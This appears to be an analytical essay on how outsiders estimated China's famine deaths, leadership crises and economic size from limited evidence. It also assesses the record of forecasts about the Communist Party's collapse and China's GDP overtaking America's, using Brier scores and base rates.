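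Foreign guests saw little of the famine. The American journalist Edgar Snow toured China in 1960 and wrote that he had looked for starving people and found none. François Mitterrand, the future French president, visited in 1961 and denied that there was a famine. Their hosts chose their routes, and the state fed the big cities at the countryside's expense.

Some people who never entered the country did better. Father La Dany, a Jesuit in Hong Kong, studied refugees' reports and letters from the mainland, and in August 1962 he estimated that 50 million people had died of hunger and related diseases. *The Other China* (London and London, 1976) reports that he also noticed a rise in the number of food parcels Hong Kong residents mailed to relatives, from 870,000 in 1959 to 3.7 million in 1961. Chinese officials played no part in producing those figures. The rise showed that the shortage was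 getting much worse, but not how many people were dying.

The Londons themselves interviewed refugees between 1965 and 1975. A man from Guangdong said that almost half of the roughly 2,000 people in his brigade had died. A peasant from Fujian said that nobody in his own small brigade had starved. Both may have been telling the truth, since conditions varied greatly from village to village. That variation made La Dany's total little more than a guess. It was higher than nearly all later estimates, but much closer to them than the visitors' reports were. The Londons complained that most serious researchers had written only of "food shortages".

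Taiwan's government magazine was also closer to the truth than the visitors, although readers had good reason to suspect propaganda because Taipei wanted the Communists to fail. In May 1961, Taiwan Review dated the start of the famine to the spring of 1959, based partly on statements by Chinese officials.

### What the CIA thought

In 2004 the US government published 37 of its old intelligence estimates on China in a book called *Tracking the Dragon*, with others on a disk. In the introduction, former intelligence officer Robert Suettinger quotes an estimate from May 1958, as the Great Leap Forward was beginning, in which analysts called Chinese statistics "not, in general, misrepresented" and judged that the country could meet its ambitious economic goals.

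By January 1961 the agency's analysts had lost that confidence. The CIA's *Crop Production in Communist China in 1960* (1961) could not reconcile official harvest claims with the reported shortages. But that spring, when the worst year of the famine was already over, the CIA's *SNIE 13-61 The Economic Situation in Communist China* (1961) still concluded that "widespread famine does not appear to be at hand", although it expected great suffering before the summer harvest.

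Analysts later assumed that deaths had risen sharply, and in December 1962 they cut their estimate of that year's population by 11 million. The table compares the new series, from the CIA's *Communist China* (1962), with the official figures China released in the 1980s, converted here to midyear. Both are in millions.

| | CIA, December 1962 | Later official figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 657 | 653 |
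| 1959 | 673 | 666 |
| 1960 | 685 | 667 |
| 1961 | 696 | 660 |
| 1962 | 706 | 666 |

The CIA estimated that China's population grew every year through a period when it actually fell, and its figure for 1962 was 40 million too high. That error includes children who were never born because their parents were hungry or separated, and the CIA's estimate was already 4 million too high in 1958, so the 40 million is not a death toll.

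One of the agencies' forecasts was accurate anyway. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate*, from September 1961, predicted that China would probably have more than 850 million people in 1971. The official figure for the end of that year is 852 million. The forecasters had started from too high a number, but a baby boom after the famine made up the difference.

### How demographers count excess deaths

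Nobody kept a reliable list of famine victims, so researchers estimate excess deaths, as they later did for Covid:

excess deaths = population × (actual death rate − normal death rate)

The simplest calculation uses China's official death rates and treats the rate for 1957, 10.8 deaths per thousand people, as normal.

| | Population (millions) | Deaths per thousand | Excess deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
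| 1958 | 653 | 12.0 | 0.8 |
| 1959 | 666 | 14.6 | 2.5 |
| 1960 | 667 | 25.4 | 9.8 |
| 1961 | 660 | 14.2 | 2.3 |

The total is about 15 million, which is where the low end of the usual range comes from. That figure is almost certainly too low, because local officials failed to register many deaths even in good years, especially those of babies, and were unlikely to keep better records in villages where half the people were starving.

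Serious demographic work on the famine began when China released its 1982 census, according to the bibliography *The Great Leap Forward and the Famine*. A survey in the same year asked about 300,000 women when they had given birth, so researchers could estimate births for each year without relying on the old registers. Since few people crossed China's borders, deaths between the 1953 and 1964 censuses should equal births minus population growth. Using reconstructions of this kind, the demographer Ansley Coale estimated about 27 million excess deaths, and the demographer Judith Banister estimated about 30 million.

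Estimates also depend on what counts as a normal death rate. If registers missed deaths before the famine too, the normal rate was higher than 10.8 per thousand. Each additional death per thousand in the normal rate lowers the four-year total by about 2.6 million. A researcher who corrects for missing deaths only in the famine years will therefore get a total that is far too high.

The best-known high estimate comes from the historian Frank Dikötter, who worked mainly in ten provincial archives. In the South China Morning Post's *45 million died in Mao's Great Leap Forward*, he calls 45 million the minimum. He started from the Chinese scholar Cao Shuji's total of about 32 million, compiled from local histories, found higher tolls in the archives for some of the same places, and raised the national figure accordingly. His estimate may be too high, because the places investigated in detail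 may have been unusually bad and he often treats 10 deaths per thousand as normal, which is probably too low for a poor country in the 1950s. The archives are more valuable as evidence of how people died. They describe officials beating villagers to death and withholding food as punishment, which a census could not show.

A few writers reject all these numbers. The Chinese mathematician Sun Jingxian argues that fewer than 4 million people died of hunger, and that much of the recorded fall in population came from migrants who were removed from one local register but not added to another. That could distort the registers, but it can't explain estimates based on the census and the survey of mothers. Monthly Review's *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward?* objects that a journal which published early famine claims had received money from a CIA front. That doesn't undermine estimates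 based on the 1982 census, which Chinese officials conducted. The better objection is that Deng Xiaoping's government, which released the data, had reason to make Mao look bad. But it also had reason to protect the Party, and its own death rates imply about 15 million deaths.

*Accounting for the Great Leap Forward*, a chapter critical of the high figures, treats the range of estimates, from 4 to 60 million deaths, as a sign that knowledge of the toll is unreliable. The best estimates are much closer together. Cao's local histories and the demographers' census work are largely separate evidence, and both point to roughly 30 million deaths.

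### Working out that Lin Biao was dead

The September 1961 estimate also predicted that a "unified" leadership would govern China in 1971. But on September 13, 1971, Defense Minister Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, died in a plane crash in Mongolia.

The Chinese government said nothing, but within days foreigners noticed that Chinese aircraft had stopped flying and that the government had canceled the October 1 parade. On September 21 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, went through the possible explanations with Nixon by phone, according to the State Department's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and the President's Assistant*. The Chinese might fear a Soviet attack, Mao might be dead, or the leaders might be fighting among themselves. Kissinger had heard that Mao's portraits were coming down, but he pointed out that if Mao had died,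 his successors would want to glorify him. He also noted that Premier Zhou Enlai was still moving around Beijing as usual while the military leaders had vanished, and he thought Zhou was probably carrying out the purge, if there was one.

This reasoning was good and partly right. Kissinger had identified the losing side, but Mao was behind the purge, with Zhou's help. Lin's name does not appear in the released text of the call.

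Two days later, the CIA's *The President's Daily Brief 23 September 1971* (1971) called the official explanation, that the parade was canceled as a "reform" to save money, "singularly thin". The analysts inferred a major problem in the leadership. Journalists guessed more freely, and Time's *More Pieces in the Chinese Puzzle* (1971) discussed speculation that Mao or Lin had died and that the former president Liu Shaoqi was involved as a defector. Liu had already died in custody in 1969.

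In late October, intelligence sources told reporters that China's top military leaders had apparently lost a power struggle, and named three who had not appeared since September 10, according to Taiwan Today. On November 6, one of Kissinger's staff confirmed to him that Lin had died in the crash. Diplomats' accounts reached the newspapers a few days later, and the Harvard sociologist Ezra Vogel said they "sound true", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Plot to Unseat Mao Foiled as Lin Piao Dies in Air Crash* (1971), which uses an older spelling of Lin's name. But in December the columnist Joseph Alsop was still suggesting that Lin might have died naturally or that the plotters had been executed, according to The Press' *Report says Lin was killed* (1971).

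Outsiders therefore took about ten days to detect a crisis and about eight weeks to learn who had died. They took much longer to learn the reasons. In July 1972, the CIA's *The Purge of Lin Piao's "Conspiratorial Clique"* accepted the essentials of the Party's case, that Lin had planned a coup, failed and fled toward the Soviet Union. It left open the possibility that the authorities had seized Lin at a seaside resort while lesser figures took the plane. Soviet investigators had already examined the bodies and confirmed that Lin was on board, but the West learned of their work only in the 1990s.

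Lin's motive for fleeing is still disputed. The CIA found the Party's story credible because it fitted earlier signs, such as Mao's removal of Lin's men from key posts around Beijing. Those signs fit equally well with Lin fleeing in fear because Mao was about to destroy him. Taiwan Today's *Mainland periscope* (1972) described a Party document, obtained by Taiwanese agents, which showed that Mao had spent the month before the crash telling regional leaders why he had to get rid of Lin. The historians Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun later argued that Lin had been a reluctant politician who rarely opposed Mao. Lin's son certainly discussed killing Mao, but nobody has shown that Lin gave the order.

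The affair also tested whether an officer's absence from public view was a reliable sign of trouble. In August 1972, the CIA's *Missing Chinese Military Leaders* counted about 200 officers who had dropped out of sight. Several men from the earlier list had just turned up at the Army Day celebrations, while about as many who had seemed safe failed to appear. The absences probably reflected a large purge, but they were a less reliable guide to what had happened to any one officer.

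### How good were the estimates?

Suettinger calls the record in *Tracking the Dragon* impressive. Year after year, the agencies correctly judged that the Party would stay in power and that nobody would effectively challenge Mao. Their 1967 forecast was a real achievement because it predicted a change. During the Cultural Revolution, they expected Mao's successors to fight over power and then gradually abandon his policies.

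The other successes are less impressive, because a forecaster who always predicts that the leader will stay in power will be right in most years. The agencies often missed changes that were already under way. In June 1954 they described a leadership of "cohesion and stability", four months after a meeting at which that leadership carried out its first major purge. In August 1960 they expected the forces holding China and the Soviet Union together to remain stronger than those dividing them for at least five years, just as Moscow was withdrawing its technicians. In August 1964 they thought a Chinese nuclear test unlikely before the end of the year, but China conducted one on October 16.

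Suettinger was a government analyst for 24 years, so he judges the agencies sympathetically. But he concedes that in the early years secret information gave them few advantages over professors and journalists in understanding the Party's inner workings.

### What the documents show about the struggle after Mao

In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), the historian Joseph Torigian checked the usual account of the power struggle after Mao's death in September 1976 against Party documents, memoirs and interviews, and found that it was wrong. According to that account, moderates arrested Mao's radical allies, the Gang of Four, and then Deng Xiaoping and his fellow reformers defeated Hua Guofeng, a dull Maoist who wanted to keep Mao's policies.

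Hua and Deng disagreed on much less than outsiders thought. Hua supported imports of foreign technology, sent officials abroad to learn from capitalist countries and backed early plans for export zones. Torigian argues that Deng won because he had far more prestige as a revolutionary veteran and closer ties to the army, and because opponents could use Hua's record under Mao against him. Senior colleagues did not choose between two programs in anything like a fair vote. Security troops had arrested the Gang of Four in a surprise operation planned outside the Party's formal procedures.

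Deng's supporters had good reason to present his victory as a victory for reform, and foreigners who read their speeches adopted that account. Analysts who explain a current purge by a policy dispute could be making the same mistake. But Deng eventually went much further than Hua had proposed, and the fact that they disagreed little in 1978 doesn't show that China would have followed the same path under Hua.

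### The dispute over *The Tiananmen Papers*

In 2001 the American scholars Andrew Nathan and Perry Link published *The Tiananmen Papers*, a collection of what appeared to be secret reports and minutes from the spring of 1989, when the leadership sent the army against protesters in Beijing. A Chinese man using the name Zhang Liang had brought the material out of China. He supplied transcripts, not the originals, so nobody could examine the paper, seals or signatures.

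Alfred Chan, a political scientist in Canada, attacked the book in the China Quarterly in 2004. He found that much of the Chinese edition matched books and reports already available, and concluded that it was partly a documentary history and partly fiction. Nathan replied in the same issue that internal reports and published accounts would naturally overlap because both drew on the same official information. He added that he had questioned the compiler at length and found him convincing.

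The overlap does little to show whether *The Tiananmen Papers* is authentic, because an honest compiler or a forger could have produced it. Independent evidence about the disputed scenes is more useful. Zhao Ziyang, the Party leader who lost his post for opposing martial law, secretly recorded his memories, which were published in 2009, after his death. He described the same split in the Standing Committee as the book does, with two members on each side and one neutral. But he said there had been no formal vote, whereas *The Tiananmen Papers* includes one. The compiler evidently had good information about each member's position, but historians should be much more careful about quoting the leaders' private conversations from the book word for word. The Xinjiang police files are stronger evidence, because journalists could check them independently.

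### The Soviet economy before and after 1991

The CIA spent decades estimating the output of the Soviet Union, another secretive Communist economy, and the Soviet collapse in 1991 gave critics a chance to check its work. Because Soviet planners set prices, money totals meant little, so the agency combined quantities such as tons of steel into its own measure of output, weighting them by estimated costs. Its research also covered farming and military spending, as James Noren describes in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance*.

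Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said that the CIA had failed in its defining mission, "to chart the course of Soviet affairs". The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* quotes and disputes this charge. Douglas MacEachin's *CIA Assessments Soviet Union* also defends the agency, but MacEachin ran its Soviet analysis from 1984 to 1989, so he was partly judging his own work. The agency's growth estimates support the defense on one point, because the agency estimated that Soviet growth had fallen from about 5 percent a year in the late 1960s to about 2 percent in the early 1980s, well below what Moscow claimed.

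The historian Martin Malia thought the failure was more fundamental, because Western economists had treated the Soviet Union as viable, like any other modern society. Marc Trachtenberg's *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) examined the economists' writings and found that many of them had recognized the slowdown early and traced it to the Soviet system itself.

The critics have a better case on the size of the economy. In the 1980s the CIA put Soviet output at roughly half of America's, while many later estimates are closer to a third. A smaller economy implies a heavier military burden. Military spending equal to 7.5 percent of American GDP would take up 15 percent of an economy half the size of America's, but 22.5 percent of one a third the size. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's long-range assessment office for four decades, argued during the Cold War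 that the CIA underestimated this burden. In *Assessing Sustainability of Command Economies and Totalitarian Regimes* (2018), he and Abram Shulsky expect the United States to face more rivals with opaque economies.

Much of the error came from mismeasuring quality, since a television nobody wanted still counted as output. Soviet leaders never had an accurate set of secret accounts, so the collapse didn't uncover one. In 1987 the Soviet economist Grigorii Khanin and a journalist calculated that national income had grown about sevenfold since 1928, while official figures showed roughly a ninetyfold increase.

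As with the Soviet Union, outsiders can detect a slowdown in China more easily than they can measure the size of its economy, and opening the archives might not reveal a true GDP figure. But an overestimate as large as the Soviet one is much less likely for Chinese factory goods. Most sell at market prices, foreigners buy them in large quantities, and foreign customs agencies record the imports. Germans' willingness to buy Chinese electric cars is evidence of the cars' value, and few Soviet televisions had to compete for buyers in this way. Apartment towers and local government projects don't have to either, so the Soviet lesson applies best to investment, where estimates of Chinese growth already disagree most.

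### Closing archives

Dikötter told the South China Morning Post that Party archives had gradually opened over the previous four or five years. The trend soon reversed. From about 2012 the Foreign Ministry withdrew most of the files it had begun releasing in 2004, and many provincial and local archives restricted access as Xi's government campaigned against "historical nihilism", the government's term for unwelcome accounts of the Party's past. Historians can still use copies they made earlier, documents held abroad and papers that private collectors bought secondhand, but they often can't go back to check a quotation or follow up a file that a colleague cited.

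The surviving documents are a biased sample. During the Cultural Revolution, Red Guards published secret speeches, which Suettinger calls a treasure trove for analysts, but the Red Guards chose material that would discredit the leaders they were attacking. Provincial archives are easier to get into than the central ones, so historians know more about hunger in the villages than about Politburo meetings.

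Officials have also destroyed some of the most important evidence. In early 1962 two grain officials and a senior statistician collected figures from every province and found that the population had fallen by tens of millions. They sent their report only to Mao and Zhou Enlai. Zhou ordered them to destroy the report and its printing plates, and later telephoned to make sure they had. One of the three, Zhou Boping, described this four decades later to the journalist Yang Jisheng, who was writing a history of the famine.

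## The record of forecasts about China's future

Anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed, without waiting decades for an archive to open. For most of this century, outsiders have predicted that the Communist Party would lose power and that China's economy would become larger than America's. As of December 2026, the Party was still in power and the American economy was still larger at market exchange rates. But some people who predicted these outcomes correctly gave reasons that turned out to be wrong.

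### Predictions of collapse

The American lawyer Gordon Chang published *The Coming Collapse of China* in 2001. In *Chang's Reply*, a response to his critics that year, he said that the collapse would come "within a decade and maybe within five years". He pointed to the government's hidden debts, such as unfunded pensions. China was about to join the World Trade Organization, and he expected foreign competition to cause social turmoil. He also noted that the leadership was about to change and that the People's Republic had never had a smooth transfer of power. He thought that text messages, which had just helped Filipinos bring down their president, could spread a revolt in China.

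Some of these dangers soon passed. Hu Jintao took over the Party peacefully in 2002, and exports grew about fivefold between 2001 and 2008. The debt was a real problem and still is. BOFIT puts China's public debt in 2025 at 127 percent of GDP, including borrowing by local governments' financing companies. But a government can carry a heavy debt for a long time, so Chang could not work out a date from the debt.

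On December 29, 2011, two days before the end of the decade his forecast covered, Chang published a "2012 Edition" of it. He admitted that he had been wrong, according to China-US Focus' *Why Do People Keep Predicting China's Collapse?* (2015). The National's *Don't write off China's ruling party just yet* quotes his new prediction that the Party would fall in 2012 and his advice to readers to "bet on it."

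Specialists took David Shambaugh more seriously because he had studied the Party for decades and had written a 2008 book about its ability to adapt. In *The Coming Chinese Crackup*, Shambaugh (2015) wrote that the "endgame" of Communist rule had begun. He listed five signs: rich people were leaving, repression had increased, loyalists were only going through the motions, corruption was everywhere, and economic reform had stalled. As evidence of the first, he cited a survey of 393 millionaires and billionaires, which found that 64 percent were emigrating or planning to.

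Several of these signs are ambiguous. A rich family may buy a house in California as insurance without expecting a revolution. Shambaugh took harsher repression as evidence of insecurity, but in the model by Gehlbach and his co-authors, a very repressive ruler mobilizes his police whether or not he is popular.

Shambaugh gave no date, so nobody can show that he was wrong, but he did suggest a test. He wrote that the endgame would "really have begun" when propaganda and security officials became lax or started to sympathize with dissidents. In *David Shambaugh on the Risks to Chinese Communist Rule*, an interview with Buckley (2015) later that month, he said that they showed no sign of this, so by his own test the endgame had not begun. He also told Buckley that his views were more nuanced than the headline. He said that the Party might bring about its own demise either by repressing people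 or by opening up, which makes his theory hard to refute.

Minxin Pei, a political scientist in California, argued in The New York Times' *Minxin Pei on the Future of Communist Rule in China* (2016) that the odds were high that China would have a very different political system by 2030. He expected the change to start with limited reform and turn into revolution. In *Transition in China?*, Pei based this forecast partly on income, because most autocracies without oil had fallen at about the level of development China was reaching. He also told the newspaper that no autocracy had lasted more than 74 years, the age at which the Soviet Union collapsed.

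Communist rule in North Korea and China has already broken that record, reaching 74 years in 2022 and 2023 respectively. The longest time a regime has survived in a small group of countries does not limit how long another can survive. Pei also thought the Party might become desperate enough to gamble on political reform in the mid-2020s, but there was no sign of this by the end of 2026. The period covered by his main forecast has four years left.

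Pei was more successful as a critic of people who thought the Party was secure. In *The Twilight of Communist Party Rule in China*, Pei (2016) argued that Xi Jinping had destroyed the arrangements that kept the elite united after 1989. Under those arrangements, leaders shared power, the most senior of them were safe from prosecution, and officials divided the profits of growth. The 2022 congress and the recent purges of the Politburo have made it even harder to argue that those arrangements survive. But Pei also called it a "safe bet" that Xi's rivals were waiting for the right moment to strike back. Nobody could test this claim, because rivals who are waiting look the same as rivals who have given up.

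### The case for resilience

Andrew Nathan was one of many scholars who expected the Party to fall after 1989. In *Authoritarian Resilience*, Nathan (2003) attributed its survival to four changes. The Party had begun to follow rules when it replaced its leaders, to promote officials more on merit, and to let specialized agencies work with less interference. It had also given people ways to complain about local officials without threatening the whole system. For example, citizens filed 98,600 lawsuits against government agencies in 1999, and their success rate in such cases had ranged from 27 to about 40 percent.

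Nathan said he was not predicting the Party's survival, but he did make a smaller prediction, which failed within months. He expected the outgoing leader, Jiang Zemin, to give up the chairmanship of the military commission in March 2003 because of a new rule about retiring at 70. Jiang kept the post until September 2004.

The rules turned out to be much weaker than Nathan thought. He wrote that no faction had the power or the will to upset them, but Xi later upset several, including the custom that leaders served two terms. Bruce Gilley, who had written a book with Nathan, was more skeptical. In his reply in the same issue, *China's Changing of the Guard* (2003), he argued that the Party's institutions still fell far short of what a modernizing country needed. The Party survived anyway, so Nathan was right that it could adapt, but the orderly succession he admired can't have been essential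 to its survival.

In April 2015, a month after Shambaugh's essay, Foreign Affairs asked 30 experts whether they agreed that the regime would not survive the next decade "without major reform" (*Will China Crumble?*, 2015). Nineteen disagreed, seven agreed and four were neutral. Those who agreed were slightly more confident, averaging 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who disagreed. Nathan strongly disagreed, with a confidence of 10. Pei and Shambaugh agreed, with a confidence of 8 each.

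The Party was still in power when the decade ended in April 2025, so the majority looks right. But several experts complained to Foreign Affairs that "major reform" was undefined. If Xi's overhaul of the army and the Party counts as major reform, the regime's survival doesn't contradict the seven experts who agreed.

| Forecast | Claim | Main reasons | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang, 2001 | Collapse within five or ten years | Hidden debts, foreign competition, a change of leaders | Wrong, and wrong again for 2012 |
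| Nathan, 2003 | The Party can adapt | Rules for succession, promotion on merit, channels for complaints | The Party survived, but Xi broke some of the rules |
| Shambaugh, 2015 | The final phase has begun | Emigration, repression, insincerity, corruption, stalled reform | No date to check |
| Pei, 2016 | A very different system by 2030 | Rising incomes, corruption, a divided elite | Not yet due |

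### What the Party's survival can prove

Forecasters often use the Brier score to grade predictions. It is the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose that one forecaster gives China's government an 80 percent chance of collapsing within ten years. A second forecaster ignores the news from China and uses a base rate, assuming that governments of this kind fall at a rate of 1.5 percent a year. Her probability for the decade is:

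1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.14

If the government survives, he scores 0.8² = 0.64 and she scores 0.14² ≈ 0.02. If it falls, he scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and she scores (0.14 − 1)² ≈ 0.74.

| | Forecast of 80 percent | Base rate of 14 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Government survives | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Government collapses | 0.04 | 0.74 |

The government's survival is evidence for the lower forecast but doesn't prove it, because even with an 80 percent risk the government had a one-in-five chance of surviving. Survival was about 4.3 times as likely if the lower forecast was right (0.86 ÷ 0.20). An observer who initially thought the two forecasts equally credible should now put the chance that the lower one was right at about 81 percent.

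A single result shows even less about whose method is better. Because the government did not collapse, a forecaster who guessed that collapse had no chance would have a perfect score. The base rate also depends on which governments count as similar to China's. If 5 percent of those governments fall each year, the risk over ten years is 40 percent, not 14. To compare methods, researchers need to score the same forecasters on many questions about many countries.

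For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Over about two decades, he collected more than 82,000 of their probability estimates. Many were estimates of how likely something, such as a country's growth or a party's hold on power, was to increase, decrease or stay about the same.

On average, the experts did little better than if they had given every outcome the same probability, and they did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Country specialists were hardly more accurate than well-read people from other fields. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who combined several smaller ones. The more often journalists consulted an expert, the less accurate that expert tended to be.

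Tetlock's study covered dozens of countries and didn't focus on China, so it doesn't show that China specialists forecast as badly as his average expert. But it is a good reason not to trust a forecast of the Party's fall, or of its survival, just because a famous specialist made it.

### When China's economy will be the largest

Forecasts of when China's economy will overtake America's depend on how the forecaster converts yuan into dollars. One method, purchasing power parity, uses the exchange rate at which the same goods would cost the same in both countries. Haircuts and rents are cheap in China, so this method makes its economy look bigger than market exchange rates do. The International Monetary Fund estimates that China overtook the United States on this measure around the mid-2010s. The disputed forecasts use market exchange rates. They include all those in the table from Goldman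 Sachs, an investment bank, and the Centre for Economics and Business Research (Cebr), a London consultancy. Goldman also adjusts for inflation.

| Year of forecast | Goldman Sachs | Cebr |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2041 | – |
| 2007 | 2027 | – |
| 2011 | About 2025 | – |
| 2013 | – | 2028 |
| 2019 | – | 2033 |
| 2020 | – | 2028 |
| 2021 | – | 2030 |
| 2022 | About 2035 | 2036 |
| 2024 | – | Not by 2039 |
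| 2025 | – | By 2045 |

Goldman brought forward its date for China's economy to overtake America's during China's boom, and pushed it back afterward. The 2022 date was ten years later than the one from 2011, according to Supply Chain Digest's *Will China Economy Overtake US* (2023). Ji, in *China GDP to surpass US around 2035, years later than previously expected*, reports that an aging population could hold back China's growth. But Daly and Gedminas (2022), who made the new forecast in *The Path to 2075*, found that American and Chinese growth from 2010 to 2019 had matched the bank's 2011 projections. One important error was in the exchange rate, as the dollar had risen sharply and reduced the dollar value of Chinese output. Daly and Gedminas expected the dollar to lose some of that strength over the next ten years, so their new date depends partly on the exchange rate.

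The consultancy Cebr has changed its forecast of when China's economy will overtake America's in response to recent events. *China Will Pass U.S. as No. 1 Economy in 2028* (McIntyre, 2013) reports that Cebr's 2013 forecast of 2028 was later than most earlier predictions. *U.S. economy to drop to No. 2 earlier due to pandemic* (Burden, 2020) reports that Cebr brought its date forward by five years because China had weathered Covid better than the West. Two years later, Cebr delayed the date by eight years, citing lockdowns and trade tensions, according to *China's growth knocked off course by Covid lockdowns* (The Times, 2022).

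Some of the consultancy's forecasts were also strangely precise. Cebr's *We forecast that China will be the world's largest economy* (2023) predicted that China would lead for only 21 years before America overtook it again in 2057. About a year and a half later, the 2025 edition of Cebr's *World Economic League Table* said that China would not take the lead in the next 15 years. The 2026 edition again predicted that China would overtake America, this time in 2045, mainly because Cebr had become more pessimistic about America.

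Small changes in the assumptions can move these dates by decades. If China's economy is a fraction *r* of America's and grows faster by *g* a year in dollars, the time it needs to catch up is approximately:

years = ln(1 ÷ *r*) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

In 2021 China's economy was about 75 percent as large as America's. If it grew 3 percentage points faster than America's, it would have caught up in about 10 years. By 2025 it was only about 65 percent as large, because American prices had risen much faster and the dollar was stronger. With the same growth advantage, it would need about 15 years to catch up. It would need 22 years with a 2-point advantage and 43 years with a 1-point advantage.

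Roland Rajah and Alyssa Leng of the Lowy Institute made a lower projection in *Revising Down the Rise of China* (2022). They expected growth to slow to about 3 percent a year by 2030 and 2 percent by 2040, because the workforce would shrink and new buildings and infrastructure would bring smaller returns. They still thought China would probably become the largest economy at market exchange rates, but never by a meaningful margin.

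### The pull of the average

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, argued that most forecasters gave too much weight to recent growth. In data for up to 142 countries, a country's growth in one decade only weakly predicted its growth in the next, with a correlation of about 0.24 to 0.36. Fast-growing countries usually slowed toward the world average of about 2 percent per person.

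The weakness of projecting past growth forward is easy to miss in rich countries. In 1916, someone who knew only Denmark's income per person and growth rate could have predicted its 2010 income per person to within about 1 percent by assuming the same growth would continue. The method worked because Denmark was already growing at close to the world average. It would have worked badly for a country growing as fast as China.

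In their simplest calculation, which compares the decade to 2010 with the one before, each extra percentage point of past growth predicted only 0.205 points of extra growth later. China's income per person had been growing at 9.74 percent a year, so the prediction, in percent, would be:

2.3 + 0.205 × 9.74 ≈ 4.3

A version that also took account of China's income level gave annual growth of 5.01 percent for 2013 to 2023 and 3.28 percent for 2023 to 2033. The table compares this with Pritchett and Summers's other scenarios.

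| Assumption for 2013 to 2023 | Growth per person, percent a year |
|---|---|
| Growth continues as before | 9.74 |
| Growth slows moderately | 7.00 |
| Regression, allowing for income | 5.01 |
| Growth falls at once to the world average | 2.00 |
| Official result | About 5.6 |

The regression came closest, even if true growth was about 4.6 percent, a percentage point below the official rate, as some of the audits and substitute measures suggest. This is impressive for a method that used almost no information about China. But it is only one country, and the margin of error was wide. For the full 20 years, Pritchett and Summers predicted growth of 3.9 percent with a standard error of 1.6 points, which is consistent with anything from near-stagnation to about 7 percent.

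Their method was less accurate over a shorter period. They criticized the International Monetary Fund for expecting growth of 6.47 percent a year per person from 2014 to 2018, but the official result was about 6.4 percent. Recent growth seems to predict the next few years fairly well but the next few decades poorly, which may be why simple extrapolation did well in Tetlock's study.

Pritchett and Summers also warned that booms tend to end suddenly, and that authoritarian rule made a sharp drop in growth more likely in China. Apart from the Covid years, official growth has declined gradually. This is only weak evidence against the warning, because the official figures are probably too smooth to show a sudden drop.

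The forecast for 2023 to 2033 looks too low so far, since officially reported growth was 5.0 percent in both 2024 and 2025 and the population shrank slightly. It could still prove right if growth slows as BOFIT expects, to about 3.5 percent in 2027 and 3 percent in 2028.

### Forecasting the announcement

In January 2025, economists surveyed by Reuters expected China to grow 4.5 percent that year, according to Yicai. In October, with only one quarter left, the International Monetary Fund expected 4.8 percent. The official result was 5.0 percent. The economists' error of half a point was quite small, given that the United States was about to raise tariffs steeply. But the government's target of "around 5 percent" was closer to the result than their forecast.

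The same rule would have been exactly right in 2024, 0.2 points too low in 2023, and 2.5 points too high in 2022.

Nobody can score these forecasts against true growth, because nobody knows what it was. Suppose the economy grows 4.0 percent and the NBS announces 4.6. An economist who correctly predicted 4.0 will be recorded as off by 0.6 points, while a colleague who predicted 4.6 because he expected officials to defend the target will be recorded as exactly right. Over several years, banks that judge economists by such records could end up rewarding those who are best at predicting the NBS's announcements. Goldman's success in predicting Chinese growth from 2010 to 2019 has the same weakness, because the bank checked its projections against official figures.

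BOFIT deals with this by forecasting actual growth and officially reported growth separately. In May, BOFIT (2026) said it expected the two to differ because the growth target was too important politically for the government to report clearly slower growth. Anyone will be able to check the forecast of reported growth in January 2027, but there may never be an agreed figure for checking the forecast of actual growth.

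Predictions about China's leaders at least have clear outcomes, if forecasters word them carefully. The Associated Press reported that Xi was "widely expected" to win a fourth term in 2027, which could mean a probability of 70 percent or 97 percent. A forecaster could instead estimate the probability that Xi will be general secretary of the Party on December 31, 2027. She could start with his age. In American life tables, a man of 73 has about a 3 percent chance of dying within a year, although Xi presumably receives better medical care than most. She would then add the chance that he retires or that his colleagues remove him. Purges should change her estimate only if they are more common before a leader loses power than when he is secure.

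### Why the forecasts disagree

Some forecasters disagree because they look at different evidence. Shambaugh drew on conferences in Beijing where Party scholars looked bored, and on a Party bookstore that was giving away Xi's pamphlets. Nathan relied on what appeared to be leaked personnel files, and on a 1993 survey in which 94 percent of respondents said they should trust and obey the government. The files described how the Party chose its leaders, which made the Party look orderly. The survey asked people directly, which probably exaggerated support for the government.

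Other forecasters had much the same evidence but used different models. Chang treated debt and protests as signs that a breaking point was near. Pei compared China with autocracies that had fallen at similar incomes, while Pritchett and Summers compared it with every country for which they had enough data. Pei and the two economists both used base rates, but Pei was predicting whether the Party would stay in power and the economists were predicting growth, which could slow to 3 percent without the Party losing power.

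Many arguments about forecasts for China are partly about definitions and measures. "Collapse" could mean civil war, the end of one-party rule or a coup that leaves the Party in charge. The claim that China has the world's largest economy is true at purchasing power parity but false at market exchange rates.

Forecasters also have reasons to be bold. Newspapers are more likely to print that the Party is about to fall than that it will probably stay in power despite its problems, and a forecaster who predicts collapse every year will seem farsighted if it ever happens. Cebr offers companies the chance to sponsor its league table and receive "media coverage around the world", and a new date for China's rise to first place makes a good headline. Cebr gave economic reasons each time it changed the date, however, and the sponsorship offer doesn't show that it made the changes for publicity.

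Predicting continuity can also carry little professional risk. Chang complained that nobody had ever been fired for extrapolating, and he had a point. Many analysts wrongly expected the Shah of Iran to survive, so none of them stood out when he fell. In the 2015 Foreign Affairs survey, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations said he expected the Party to last for now, but joked that if it fell the next day he would claim to have seen it coming.
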